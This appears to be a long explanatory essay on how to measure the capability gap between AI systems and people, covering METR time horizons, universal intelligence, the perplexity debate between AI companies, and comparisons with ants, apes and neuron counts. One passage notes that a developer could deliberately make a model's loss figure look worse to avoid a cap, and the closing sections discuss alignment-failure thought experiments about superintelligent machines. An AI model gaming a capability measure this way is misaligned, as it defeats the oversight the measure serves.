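METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and time them. They then test a model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The model's time horizon is the point on the curve at which it succeeds half the time. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the model's horizon, the chance of success is roughly

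1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*))),

where β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A time horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in five minutes or need a day. The horizon also depends on the success rate required. In METR's original study, published in 2025, horizons at 80 per cent success were only about a fifth as long as those at 50 per cent.

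A time horizon has a unit and a true zero, so it makes sense to say that it has doubled. But longer tasks also differ in other ways. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a forum post from 2025, objects that METR's short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, while the long tasks need specialist knowledge of programming and machine learning. A rising horizon may therefore reflect more knowledge as well as more persistence. That is a fair criticism of the name "time horizon", but less so of the measure, since long tasks outside the laboratory usually need more knowledge too.

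METR's time horizon cannot measure performance on problems that no person has solved, because there is no human completion time to record. It is therefore least useful for the largest capability gaps.

The same lead can also make one model look about two, four or eight times as capable as another, depending on the unit. According to Epoch AI, five points on its index corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon when the index was launched, so a ten-point lead meant a horizon about four times as long. By the index's own formula, the same ten points multiply the ratio of marks gained to marks lost by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI.

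### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Human tests and human hours favour the things that humans do. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that mentions people nowhere. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and write it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ).

π is an agent, meaning anything that acts, and μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions and produces rewards. *V* is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and simpler environments get more weight. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight.

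No computer can calculate the sum exactly. There are infinitely many environments, and no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given result, because a shorter candidate may still be running with no way to tell whether it will ever stop. Researchers can approximate the measure by sampling programs, but the score then depends on which programs they sample and how long each one runs.

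The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem. Legg and Hutter's formula weights each environment by the length of its program, which depends on the idealised computer chosen to run it. Suppose an environment resembling chess takes 3 bits on one machine and an environment resembling a maze takes 6, giving them weights of 1/8 and 1/64. An agent that is perfect at chess and useless in mazes then scores eight times as high on these two environments as an agent with the opposite talents. On another machine the program lengths could be reversed, and the maze-solver would score eight times as high.

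Mathematicians usually dismiss differences between reference machines, because the length of any program varies between two machines by at most a fixed number of bits. But here the length is an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 10^30. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any behaviour a computer could carry out, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. A program that always does the same thing could therefore count as almost perfectly intelligent on a suitably chosen machine.

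Restricting the choice to natural machines would not settle the matter, because there is no agreed definition of "natural". The formula's scores also have an upper limit, which is hard to reconcile with the multiples quoted in public. If a person scored a fifth of the maximum, no possible mind could score more than five times as much.

### How well a model predicts text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to compare AI models by their perplexity, which measures how well a model's own predictions match a text, and to base shared safety standards on it. He favours this measure because of how language models are trained. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that this stage, called pretraining, is the main source of a model's intelligence,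 and that later methods mostly harness that intelligence.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and gives a probability to every possible next token. The tester notes the probability *p* that it gave to "chocolate", does the same for every other token in the text, and averages:

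log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*,

where *N* is the number of tokens. Researchers also call this number the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity itself is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the company's figures. Raschka's explanation uses the natural logarithm, the usual choice in machine learning, and the last two columns below assume that OpenAI's figures do too. The typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens.

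| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

The loss fell by 23 per cent between GPT-3.5, which made mistakes in school algebra, and a model producing new mathematics. That percentage does not depend on the base of the logarithm. If the logarithms were to base 2, the typical probabilities would still rise only modestly, from 50 to 53 to 59 per cent.

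The change looks small partly because it is an average per token. Over a file of a thousand tokens, a difference of 0.23 per token adds up to 230, so the later model gives the actual file a probability about 10^100 times as high. The same change can therefore be described as a 23 per cent reduction or as a factor of about 10^100, and neither figure measures how many times more intelligent the later model is.

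Zero loss is also the wrong baseline, because some of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect predictor, and nobody knows how much. If this unavoidable loss were 0.6 on OpenAI's test, the avoidable loss would have fallen from 0.39 to 0.16, or by more than half. If it were 0.3, the avoidable loss would have fallen from 0.69 to 0.46, or by a third.

Loss is good for detecting a change of pace within one company. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at 13 OpenAI models tested on the same private sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. This is useful evidence that pretraining has accelerated, but it doesn't show that ability is growing seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,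 notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more able. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but we can't tell from the loss alone what those abilities would be.

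### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December 2026 with his company's figures. He objects that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. The table shows the effect on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Its figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the exchange.

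| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on Epoch's scale, more than the 20 points between the two models that anchor it. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit on how low a model's loss can go could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

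Claude's losses are about a third of the OpenAI models' losses, but this doesn't mean that Claude predicts text three times as well, because each company tests on its own data and in its own units. How the text is divided into tokens can also change the result, since longer tokens are harder to guess.

A developer could also make the number look worse on purpose. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite no matter how capable it is. According to 机器之心, Kaplan makes the more practical argument that customers don't pay for low loss, so a company could let it rise at almost no cost, whereas deliberately scoring low on an index of useful abilities would usually mean a worse product.

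Ivanov also estimated how much ability grows while loss stays the same, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss (log-perplexity) of the base model behind each one, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted a straight-line formula that predicts the Epoch score from the loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of that pace would have continued even if models had not become better at predicting text.

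That estimate supports a middle position between Pachocki and Kaplan. Loss and date together accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, so loss clearly carries information about ability, but the same loss can correspond to quite different abilities in different years. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models. It might also change if a cap on loss led developers to put more effort into improving models in other ways.

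### Where people stand on the perplexity scale

Loss is a much worse measure for comparing models with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues asked volunteers to predict text, as language models do in pretraining. In one experiment, people read part of a text and guessed the next token. In another, they judged how likely one possible continuation was compared with another, and the researchers used these judgments to estimate a human perplexity. People did consistently worse than even GPT-3 Ada, one of the smallest versions of GPT-3.

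At that time, people could do many things that Ada could not, such as planning a holiday or writing a working program of any length. Machines therefore passed people on the perplexity scale before they could do most human jobs. A machine's lead over people at predicting text does not indicate its lead at anything else, so the human score would make a poor baseline for any limit on how far AI may exceed people.

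Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains an approach by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu that gives loss a more human unit. Imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The more the model's predictions differ from real human writing, the faster the judge collects evidence. If *L* is the model's loss, *H* is the unpredictable part of human text, and *T* is the evidence the judge needs, the model survives for about

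*T* / (*L* − *H*)

tokens. Halving the avoidable loss doubles the length of text that passes as human. This is a genuine ratio scale, but the best possible result on it is to write exactly as people do. A machine that wrote better proofs than any person might be caught sooner.

### A gap without a single scale

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, thinks it is a mistake to look for a single scale of intelligence. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a squirrel and a blue whale, which no existing measurement can do. In Kelly's example, a squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could, but is hopeless at much else. Kelly argues that minds combine many abilities in different proportions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Kelly adds that engineers cannot maximise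 everything at once, and expects that no single machine will do everything better than people.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the case more carefully. They accept that general intelligence exists and comes in degrees, and define it much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to use information to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. But they argue that any way of listing all the goals and environments and weighting them is arbitrary. If one reasonable formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another equally reasonable formula will give a very different number. Legg and Hutter's trouble with reference machines is a mathematical instance of the same problem.

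They call AI a "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses do not follow the human pattern. A system may have superhuman insight in a field and still make errors there that few people would. They argue that such errors do not rule out outstanding general intelligence, nor does a high score on an IQ test prove it. Their argument counts against both optimistic and dismissive views of AI, and the four-axis study gives it some support.

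Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* that there can be a wide gap in capability between two kinds of mind, as there is between humans and chimpanzees, even if no single scale measures intelligence. They allow that AI may run into plateaus and bottlenecks, but see no reason to expect these close to the human range.

The reply is logically sound. If a machine beats a person at every one of a thousand tasks, it comes out ahead under any weighting of the tasks. "More capable" therefore has a clear meaning without a scale of intelligence, and Kelly goes too far in calling the phrase meaningless. The weights matter only when each side wins some of the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect such mixed results even from the most capable systems, which is a good reason for definitions of superintelligence to require only "nearly all" tasks.

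Suppose a machine does twice as much as a person at half of a thousand tasks and a million times as much at the other half. The machine is certainly ahead, but its average advantage can be anywhere between two and a million times, depending on how the tasks are weighted. Some choice of weights would make it "ten thousand times smarter".

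## How far apart are ants, apes and people when they are tested?

Writers often illustrate a large capability gap by comparing people with ants or chimpanzees. Researchers have measured parts of both gaps, but fair tests are hard to design because most problems that suit one species are meaningless to the other. Moving heavy objects is an exception, since people and about 1 per cent of ant species do it in teams.

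### The same maze for ants and people

In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave longhorn crazy ants and human volunteers the same puzzle at different sizes. Both species had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers connected by two narrow slits. The load fits through only if the carriers turn it in a particular, roundabout sequence. Pushing the long end of the T into the first slit is the wrong first move, though it is the obvious one.

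Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) reports that the ants, each about three millimetres long, worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80, while people worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in a group of 26. The researchers had left the ants' load in a bag of cat food overnight, so the ants took it for food and hauled it towards their nest. People pulled on handles that measured their force. In some trials the researchers banned speech and gestures and had the volunteers wear surgical masks and sunglasses, so that they could communicate only through the load, as the ants did. The ants' scent trails gave them little advantage. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, explains in Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* that an ant can learn from a scent where the nest is, which it already knows, but not how wide a doorway is.

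The team measured success by the distance the load travelled and the number of attempts. Giancotti summarises the results in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*. The human percentages are approximate because they are readings from a chart.

| Solvers | Result |
|---|---|
| One ant | Very few ever succeeded |
| About 7 ants | About half succeeded eventually |
| About 80 ants | All succeeded eventually |
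| One person | About 60% succeeded in under 13 attempts |
| People in silent groups | About 17% of groups succeeded in under 13 attempts |
| People in talking groups | About 75% of groups succeeded in under 13 attempts |

People did better than ants on average, and Feinerman told Nautilus that one person solves the puzzle more easily than a big group of ants. The results overlapped only where the best ant groups beat the worst human ones, so the line Nautilus ran with its article, that a group of ants beats a group of humans, is misleading. Human groups that could talk did about as well as individuals or slightly better, so Dreyer and colleagues' summary that people do worse in larger groups is true only of the silent groups.

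### Why the ants gained from numbers

A simple model of the ants' behaviour accounts for most of their improvement. An ant that has just grabbed the load pulls it towards the nest for about ten seconds, then mostly pulls in the direction the load is already moving. One newcomer can swing the load around in a small group, so the load wanders and gets stuck in dead ends, but a newcomer makes little difference in a group of 80. When the load hits a wall, it slides along until it reaches an opening, much as a person can get through many mazes by keeping one hand on the wall. No ant remembers which way the group was going, but the load's steady motion preserves that information. Dreyer and colleagues describe this as a short-term memory that belongs to the group.

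Larger groups of ants hold their course better when carrying a load, but they are harder to redirect. In *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* (2025), a small robot tugged at the load as a newly arrived ant would. The ants responded most at an intermediate group size, where their motion was changing from disordered to ordered.

The gain also depends on how hard the puzzle is. *Unlike humans, ants work better in larger groups* (Paul, 2026) describes a follow-up in which Feinerman's team varied the mazes and kept the weight per ant constant. Groups of nearly every size managed the easy mazes, and the large groups did better only on the hard ones. The team also compared the ants with a computer model in which gravity and random jolts moved the load (NEWSru.co.il, *Большие группы муравьев справляются со сложными задачами лучше компьютерной модели*, 2026). The model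 did about as well as the ants on simple mazes but worse on difficult ones. The researchers also had to adjust it for each maze, while the ants followed the same rules everywhere. Feinerman does not yet know whether this flexibility comes from the individual ants' brains or from some property of large groups.

### Why people did not

The force meters showed that in the silent human groups, the first few people to pull settled the direction, in effect by majority vote, and everyone else quickly joined in. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people gave up their own ideas and chose the move they expected others to choose. That was usually the obvious move, and obvious moves work badly in this puzzle. Ants avoid disagreements over which move to make because no ant has a plan of its own.

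Groups that could talk spent tens of seconds discussing a move before trying it. This removed most of the damage, but according to Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, they only matched their average member and not their best one. Some arithmetic suggests how much ability they wasted. If 60 per cent of people can solve the puzzle alone within the limit, and their chances are independent, then the probability that a group of six contains at least one solver is

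1 − 0.4^6 ≈ 99.6 per cent.

The talking groups managed about 75 per cent. Nearly all of them probably included someone who could have led the rest through, but they failed to find or follow that person.

People may find it hard to tell good ideas from bad ones in geometric puzzles. In *The more the merrier?*, researchers showed correct solutions to people who had just failed to solve a puzzle. On a hard route-planning problem, 88 per cent accepted the correct solution, but on a hard geometric one only 36 per cent did. A person who has solved a geometric puzzle may therefore struggle to persuade others that the solution is right.

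Groups of other animals can do better than this. *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)* compares real groups of these small monkeys with "virtual" groups, made by pooling the scores of animals tested alone. The real groups solved more problems, and did so faster, largely because the monkeys kept trying for longer, especially after one of them had succeeded. So working in a group can help even animals that are much cleverer than ants.

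The results of the best ants and the worst people do overlap, but on a single maze task that left out most of what makes people capable. Giancotti notes that nobody had a day to think, a pen, a computer, a book of geometric puzzles or any training. With a scale drawing and a cardboard T, most adults could probably work out the moves in advance. The researchers also chose a task at which crazy ants are unusually good.

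### Apes and two-year-olds

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half on the same 16 tasks, the Primate Cognition Test Battery. The physical tasks included tracking a reward hidden under a cup as the experimenter moved the cups, choosing the larger of two amounts, and reaching something with a stick. The social tasks included following someone's gaze, understanding a pointing finger, and copying a way of opening a tube.

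| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children have a specific early lead over apes in the skills needed to learn from other people, rather than simply being more intelligent in general. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* notes that bonobos showed a similar pattern in a later study.

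Victoria Wobber and colleagues reported in 2014 that children and apes performed alike on physical tasks at age two, but that by age four the children were ahead, while the apes had stayed at about the same level. The children's lead on social tasks also grew over the same period. Comparing an adult ape with a toddler therefore tests the human early in development, and the result would be very different with a human adult.

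Other species' scores raise doubts about how finely the battery can distinguish between minds. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reported that 18 macaques and baboons scored largely like apes. *The lemur baseline* reported that three species of lemur, whose brains are much smaller, did worse than monkeys and apes on the physical tasks but matched them on the social ones. Young ravens, tested on a version adapted for birds, performed much like adult apes except on spatial tasks. These animals may be closer in ability than most people would guess, the tasks may be too easy or too coarse to separate them, or both.

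David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins argue that social comparisons like this one confuse the effects of species with those of upbringing. The children had spent their lives among people who pointed at things and talked to them, and members of their own species ran the tests. Many of the apes were orphans living in sanctuaries. Apes raised in close contact with people tend to be better at following a pointing finger, so experience may explain part of the social gap. It probably does not explain all of it, since even apes raised in human homes do not learn as children do.

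People do not outperform apes on every test. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa briefly showed five numerals on a touchscreen, then covered them with white squares. After seeing the numerals for a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu touched the squares in the right order about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for university students. Ayumu had practised far more, and later studies found that people could reach similar scores with training, but his performance was still remarkable for an animal thought to be far less capable than people.

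### How well do neuron counts predict performance?

The distance between species would be easy to measure if intelligence depended mainly on the number of neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way to count neurons by turning brain tissue into a uniform soup of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in samples of it. Most of the figures in the table come from such counts. The chimpanzee's are estimates, and the ant's is a widely quoted round number. The pallium is the part of a bird's brain that corresponds roughly to a mammal's cerebral cortex.

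| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | about 250,000 | has neither |
| Mouse | 71 million | 14 million |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 28 billion | 6 to 7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

A person has about 340,000 times as many neurons as an ant, 1,200 times as many as a mouse and three times as many as a chimpanzee. Neuron counts put these four in a plausible order of capability, but they would also make an elephant, which has three times as many neurons as a person, three times as capable. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found that 97.5 per cent of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. They suggest that the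 elephant may have so many neurons there because of special needs in sensing and moving, perhaps including control of the trunk.

The elephant ranks just below the chimpanzee when only cortical neurons are counted. Neuron counts also help explain what birds can do. A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams, a small fraction of a chimpanzee's, but its neurons are so densely packed that its pallium has more of them than a long-tailed macaque's cortex. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* uses such cases to argue that the number of cortical neurons strongly influences what a species can do. But a raven performs about as well as a chimpanzee on much of the battery with only about a fifth as many of these neurons.

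In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that a long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. They used a different counting method, which may account for some of the difference, and nobody has given pilot whales tests like the primate battery. But if the figure is roughly right, the number of cortical neurons alone can't explain why people build ships and whales don't, and hands, language and life on land must matter as well.

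Brain size relative to body size, an older measure, works no better. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that this measure gives the wrong result for capuchin monkeys and gorillas. Absolute brain size does better in some comparisons and, according to *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, is strongly related to self-control and to a combined score for several other abilities.

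Researchers can also test the theory within a single species. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) reviews the results and calls them equivocal. Guppies bred for larger brains show an advantage, studies of laboratory mice have found none, and in humans the effect seems moderate and differs between the sexes. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* notes that neurons also differ in how many connections they have, how far apart they are and how fast they carry signals.

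Bumblebees can also solve new problems, though they have about a million neurons at most. University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* describes an insect version of a 1910s experiment in which chimpanzees moved boxes to reach bananas. The bees had learned that a blue artificial flower meant a reward. When the researchers moved the flower to the ceiling, bees that had never practised the solution rolled a ball underneath and climbed on it. According to KRDO, they could still do this when they couldn't see the flower from the ball's starting point. One impressive feat is therefore poor evidence of how many neurons a mind needs, though this result doesn't make bees the equals of chimpanzees.

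The maze and battery results also show that it is hard to infer capability from neuron counts. Eighty ants have about 20 million neurons in total, fewer than one mouse, while 26 people have over two trillion. That is more than 100,000 times as many, yet there was still some overlap in the results. Children of two and a half already have roughly the adult number of neurons, about three times as many as a chimpanzee, but they did no better than chimpanzees on the physical tasks. Neuron counts are useful for roughly ranking mammals or birds, but the ratio between two counts is a very poor guide to the ratio between two performances.

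### What people inherit from earlier generations

Most of what a modern adult can do, such as treating an infection or crossing an ocean, depends on knowledge that nobody could have worked out alone. This knowledge grows through what anthropologists call cumulative culture, in which people learn a skill from others, occasionally improve it, and pass the improved version on. Even the dinner fork developed through a series of worse designs. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* argues that a population of individuals with fairly weak intelligence can, over generations, produce things far more sophisticated than any genius could invent.

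The same paper retells the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of bitter manioc, where people who copy their elders are better off than people who reason for themselves. The root contains cyanide, and people make it safe by soaking and toasting it at length. Amounts too small to taste can still cause serious illness over the years, so a clever cook who dropped the tedious steps would notice no difference in the meal and might never connect the illness with the change.

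Some expeditions have been something like the reverse experiment, because they took able adults away from the knowledge they needed. Robert Burke and William Wills set out from Melbourne in 1860 with camels, horses and tonnes of supplies to cross Australia from south to north. They got close to the north coast but ran out of food on the way back, at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha ate. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers probably did not prepare it properly. They ate large amounts but grew weaker, and Burke and Wills died in 1861. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* cites the expedition as evidence that individual inventiveness can't account for such local knowledge.

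A group can also lose knowledge and capability while its members' brains stay the same, so brain scans and neuron counts could not detect the cause. In the 1820s an epidemic among the Inuit of north-west Greenland killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fish spears. The survivors went without these tools for some forty years, although they remembered them and badly needed them. Their ability to hunt recovered after Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them the skills again.

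Some researchers put more weight on the individual. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* describes the rival idea of a "cognitive niche", in which people succeed mainly by thinking, and evolution favoured an "improvisational intelligence" that could solve new problems on the spot. This view does not explain why Burke and Wills starved, but it is partly right. Somebody had to come up with each improvement, and groups of chimpanzees have had millions of years to accumulate technology without getting much beyond simple tools.

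Raising an ape among people is the most direct way to test what culture can do for a different brain. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son Donald. Gua was ahead in some skills at first, but over nine months she never learned to speak, while Donald started to copy her food calls. Another home-raised chimpanzee, Viki, learned to say about four words after years of training. Chimpanzees therefore pick up only a little of the human culture around them. People depend on culture too, and may starve beside a creek full of food if they lack the right one. Because brain and culture each add so much less without the other, the difference between apes and people can't be split into a percentage for each.

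Evolution may also have linked the ability to learn from others with the ability to learn alone. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. All the animals lived in zoos under similar conditions, but the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the theory that species with more chances to learn from others evolve to be better at learning alone, although a comparison of two species can't establish it.

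Culture also makes it harder to say which mind is being tested. According to *The origins of human cumulative culture*, human groups spread knowledge among specialists until the division of labour becomes irreversible. A surgeon, for example, depends on chemists and toolmakers whose jobs the surgeon could not do. Testing a surgeon in a hospital would therefore partly measure other people's knowledge and work, most of which a test of one adult in an empty room would miss.

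The gap between two species therefore varies from task to task, and the pattern depends on how many individuals work together and what they have inherited. The gap can also change quickly. People and chimpanzees 30,000 years ago had brains much like those of their descendants today, but the people could not read, farm or smelt metal. Almost all the growth in the gap since then has come from culture.

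## What do comparisons with ants, mice and chimpanzees show about future machines?

The gaps between people and other animals are real, though they vary from task to task. Writers who use them to discuss future machines usually argue in three steps. First, people differ from ants in some way. Second, because of this difference, people do something to ants, such as bulldozing their nests to build a road. Third, a future mind will differ from people in the same way, so it will do something similar to us.

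The argument works only if the difference that leads road builders to bulldoze ants will also exist between the machine and people. Road builders are far more capable than ants, but they also don't care much about ants and can't ask them to move. If either the indifference or the inability to communicate explains the bulldozing, a capable machine that cared about people, or could talk to them, might behave quite differently.

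### Three jobs for a comparison

The most modest use of comparisons with animals is to illustrate that large gaps between minds exist, such as the one between a person and a beetle. But this example covers only the distance below us, and we can't infer from it how far above us a mind could be.

Some writers also use an animal to estimate how large the future gap will be, but the estimate depends on which animal they choose. Humans have hundreds of thousands of times as many neurons as ants but only three times as many as chimpanzees. Writers who expect a vast gap will tend to choose the ant and more cautious writers the chimpanzee, and the comparison can't show which choice is better. Chalmers reasonably uses the mouse only to define superintelligence, but a definition is not evidence that anyone could build such a machine.

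The capability gap alone isn't enough to predict how the stronger side will treat the weaker. People poison mice in kitchens, keep them as pets and breed them by the million for laboratories, and the gap is the same in all three cases. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health stopped supporting biomedical research on chimpanzees, although the animals' abilities had not changed. The gap does help explain why neither mice nor chimpanzees had any say in these decisions, so it is better evidence of which side will hold the power to decide than of how that side will use it.

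### People who work for ants

The most detailed version of the ant comparison raises a different worry, that even a machine that wanted to obey people might be impossible to instruct sensibly if it were capable enough. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer imagines that people have somehow come to serve ants. They do what the ants want, as the ants themselves would understand it, rather than looking after them as a kindly zookeeper would. The story is told through seven short memoirs by these human servants.

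In one memoir, the people build bridges for their ant colonies and rush to spear any anteater that comes near. They are loyal and good at their work, but they have never studied anything beyond it, because an ant's world contains nothing like science. When a disease starts killing the ants, the people don't know what to do, and the colonies collapse.

In another scenario, the people are free to act as they like, and they get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters close to an ant colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, drop the animals beside the nests and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before it is killed. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm. Conitzer contrasts this with the familiar story of a machine that turns everything into paperclips, where the mistake seems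 obvious to any human reader. If the gap between future machines and people were as wide as the one between people and ants, people might never be able to understand what had happened to them.

The last memoir describes a council that tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything people understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop quickly. Its members disagreed about this, and they gave up asking the ants long ago. Conitzer doubts the question has an answer, since an ant able to understand it would have to be a very different creature.

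In some of the other memoirs, people follow tighter rules, such as only answering the ants' questions or only taking actions that ants would recognise. Under both of these rules, a fungus wipes out colonies that an antifungal treatment might have saved. Ants have concepts for things like food, nests and predators, while people's options include medicines, farms and spacecraft. Instructions that use only the ants' concepts will either forbid most of the useful options or fail to forbid some terrible ones. Conitzer suspects that instructions from people to a superintelligence would have the same fault.

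The weak point in the comparison is the step from ants to people, because people can judge a result from a description, which ants cannot do. A patient who has no idea how an operation works can still tell the surgeon that keeping their voice matters more to them than living two years longer. The machine would need to describe results honestly, and some of its options might not fit any description that people could follow, but people would still be much better placed than ants.

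Conitzer raises doubts about his own comparison with ants. People and ants both evolved, whereas people would build the machine, and ants could never have brought people under their control in the first place. He thinks neither point matters much, because he is asking only what success would look like. He takes more seriously the possibility that AI researchers have a less extreme machine in mind, one that might understand each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to its decisions. Conitzer does not find such a machine very plausible. He thinks it more realistic that a machine could be vastly better than people at some things, such as engineering, and still worse at others. His thought experiment assumes a gap as wide as the one between people and ants, so it isn't evidence that the gap will be that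 wide.

### Would a machine trade with people?

Some people hope that very capable machines would leave humanity in peace because both sides could gain from trade. A common objection is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) replies that this misunderstands the case of ants, which could do many jobs that people would gladly pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops or carrying glue into a crack. People can't get most of this work by force, which only lets them kill the ants and take their crumbs.

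Grace estimates a wage for the ants. If an ant eats two milligrams of food a day, a million ants need two kilograms, or about three dollars' worth of sugar. Grace raises this to five dollars to tempt them away from foraging. A colony that strips a 1.5-kilogram carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, and Grace guesses that a small cafeteria's floor collects 50 grams of crumbs a day. Human cleaners in America charge around 35 dollars an hour. Although few cafeteria owners would want a million ants on the floor, these rough guesses make it plausible that both sides could gain.

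According to Grace, the main obstacle to trade between people and ants is that they can't communicate. Nobody can tell ants what to do or make them understand that they will be paid, and ants may lack the memory to keep a promise. If ants could understand that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would be better off. People and AI systems already talk to each other, so this obstacle would not prevent trade between them.

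One strong objection from Grace's readers is that people can communicate with many animals and still don't bargain with them. A sheepdog understands a range of commands and does valuable work, but its owner decides what it gets in return, and people breed sheepdogs for obedience. Beekeepers take the honey and leave sugar syrup in its place. People can also use ants without communicating with them. Citrus growers in southern China have put weaver ant nests in their trees since about the fourth century so that the ants eat the pests.

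Another objection is that the ants' trouble with communication is largely a lack of intelligence. A colony that understood the word "clean" would still have to plan the work, notice when it was finished and remember the agreement the following week. This weakens Grace's account of the ants, but not the claim about people, who can do all of this.

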